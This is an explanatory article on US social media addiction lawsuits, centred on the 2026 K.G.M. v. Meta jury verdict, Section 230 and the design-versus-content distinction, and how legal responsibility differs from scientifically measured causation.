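The outcome of a US lawsuit against a platform can depend on whether it concerns the platform's design or its users' posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. As the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* explains, plaintiffs have responded by blaming features that encourage compulsive use, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation systems, instead of particular posts.

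A recommender system is hard to place on either side of this line because the company designs it, but it affects people mostly by choosing which of other people's posts they see. Someone who becomes ill after watching hundreds of diet videos could blame the videos or the software that selected them. Nasca's parents sued TikTok over their son's death, and a judge dismissed the case in 2025 after the company invoked Section 230. Their appeal was pending in August 2026.

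A young woman known in court as K.G.M. said that Instagram, YouTube and other platforms had harmed her mental health. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) let her case go to a jury. K.G.M. had produced evidence that Instagram's features harmed her by drawing her into compulsive viewing, though Meta could argue at trial that posts, rather than those features, had caused her injuries.

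Pearl Cohen's *California state court jury find Meta and Google liable for teen addiction*, a law firm's summary, reports that Kuhl also declined to apply a "but-for" test. That test would make a platform immune whenever the harm could not have happened without users' posts. It would protect almost any design, because compulsive scrolling requires posts to scroll through.

### What the jury decided

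TikTok and Snap settled with K.G.M. before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury answered the same main questions about each remaining company. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, these included:

- whether Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram;
- whether this negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.;
- whether Meta knew, or should have known, that the design or operation was likely to be dangerous when minors used it in a foreseeable way.

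The jury answered yes to all three, and did the same for YouTube. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to Google, which owns YouTube. NBC News reports that jurors deliberated for nearly 44 hours over nine days and at one point told the judge they were struggling to agree about one of the companies.

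Jurors could not base their decision on the content of the posts and videos, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties had other causes, including a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But she did not have to show that the platforms were the only or main cause.

The jury's answers don't show what it thought of the recommender system, because the questions concerned each platform's "design or operation" as a whole. AEI's *Why the feel good K.G.M. social media verdict is troubling* names infinite scroll and autoplay among the features in dispute, while Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm, also lists notifications and algorithmic amplification. A juror who blamed only autoplay and another who blamed only the recommender system could both have answered yes.

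After the trial, Meta argued that Section 230 protected it because K.G.M.'s addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos. Kuhl's court refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July 2026, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported, and YouTube appealed within days of Meta.

The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* says one issue on appeal will probably be whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms. If courts find that it does, plaintiffs may have to rely more on claims about autoplay and infinite scroll, even if ranking caused more of the harm. The AEI article argues that the plaintiff's lawyers avoided both Section 230 and constitutional protections for speech by treating the platforms as defective goods.

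### Settlements and other verdicts

The verdict does not bind other courts, and thousands of similar cases are pending. Many of the test cases have ended without a trial. By August 2026 TikTok had settled all five personal injury cases that courts had scheduled for that year. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial in October, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

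Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The size of a settlement is poor evidence of how much harm a platform did, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid even a small chance of a much larger penalty.

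Verdicts against social media companies may also have little to do with their feeds. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection laws, in a case about its failure to protect children from sexual predators. Meta said it would appeal.

### Legal responsibility and scientific cause

A jury decides whether a company is responsible for harm to a particular person. In negligence law, the company's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm but need not have been the sole cause, according to Thomson Reuters' (2026) analysis of the K.G.M. case. Researchers use a scientific trial to estimate how much an outcome changes, usually on average, when they change one thing. The jury assigned Meta 70 per cent of the two companies' responsibility, which doesn't mean that Instagram caused 70 per cent of K.G.M.'s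 distress.

A jury can correctly find that a platform feature harmed someone even when a sound experiment finds no effect. Suppose a feature raises anxiety by 1 SD in one user in a hundred and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.01 SD, and an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so most experiments would find nothing.

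A jury could also blame a platform for harm it didn't cause. Jurors can weigh medical records and expert testimony about one person, but they have no comparison group and can't see how that person would have fared with a different feed. If K.G.M. would have become just as anxious without Instagram, her years of heavy use might look much the same in court.

The instruction to ignore content made the jury's task even harder, because jurors had to separate the harm caused by compulsive viewing from the harm caused by what K.G.M. viewed. Researchers have trouble separating the two even in experiments.
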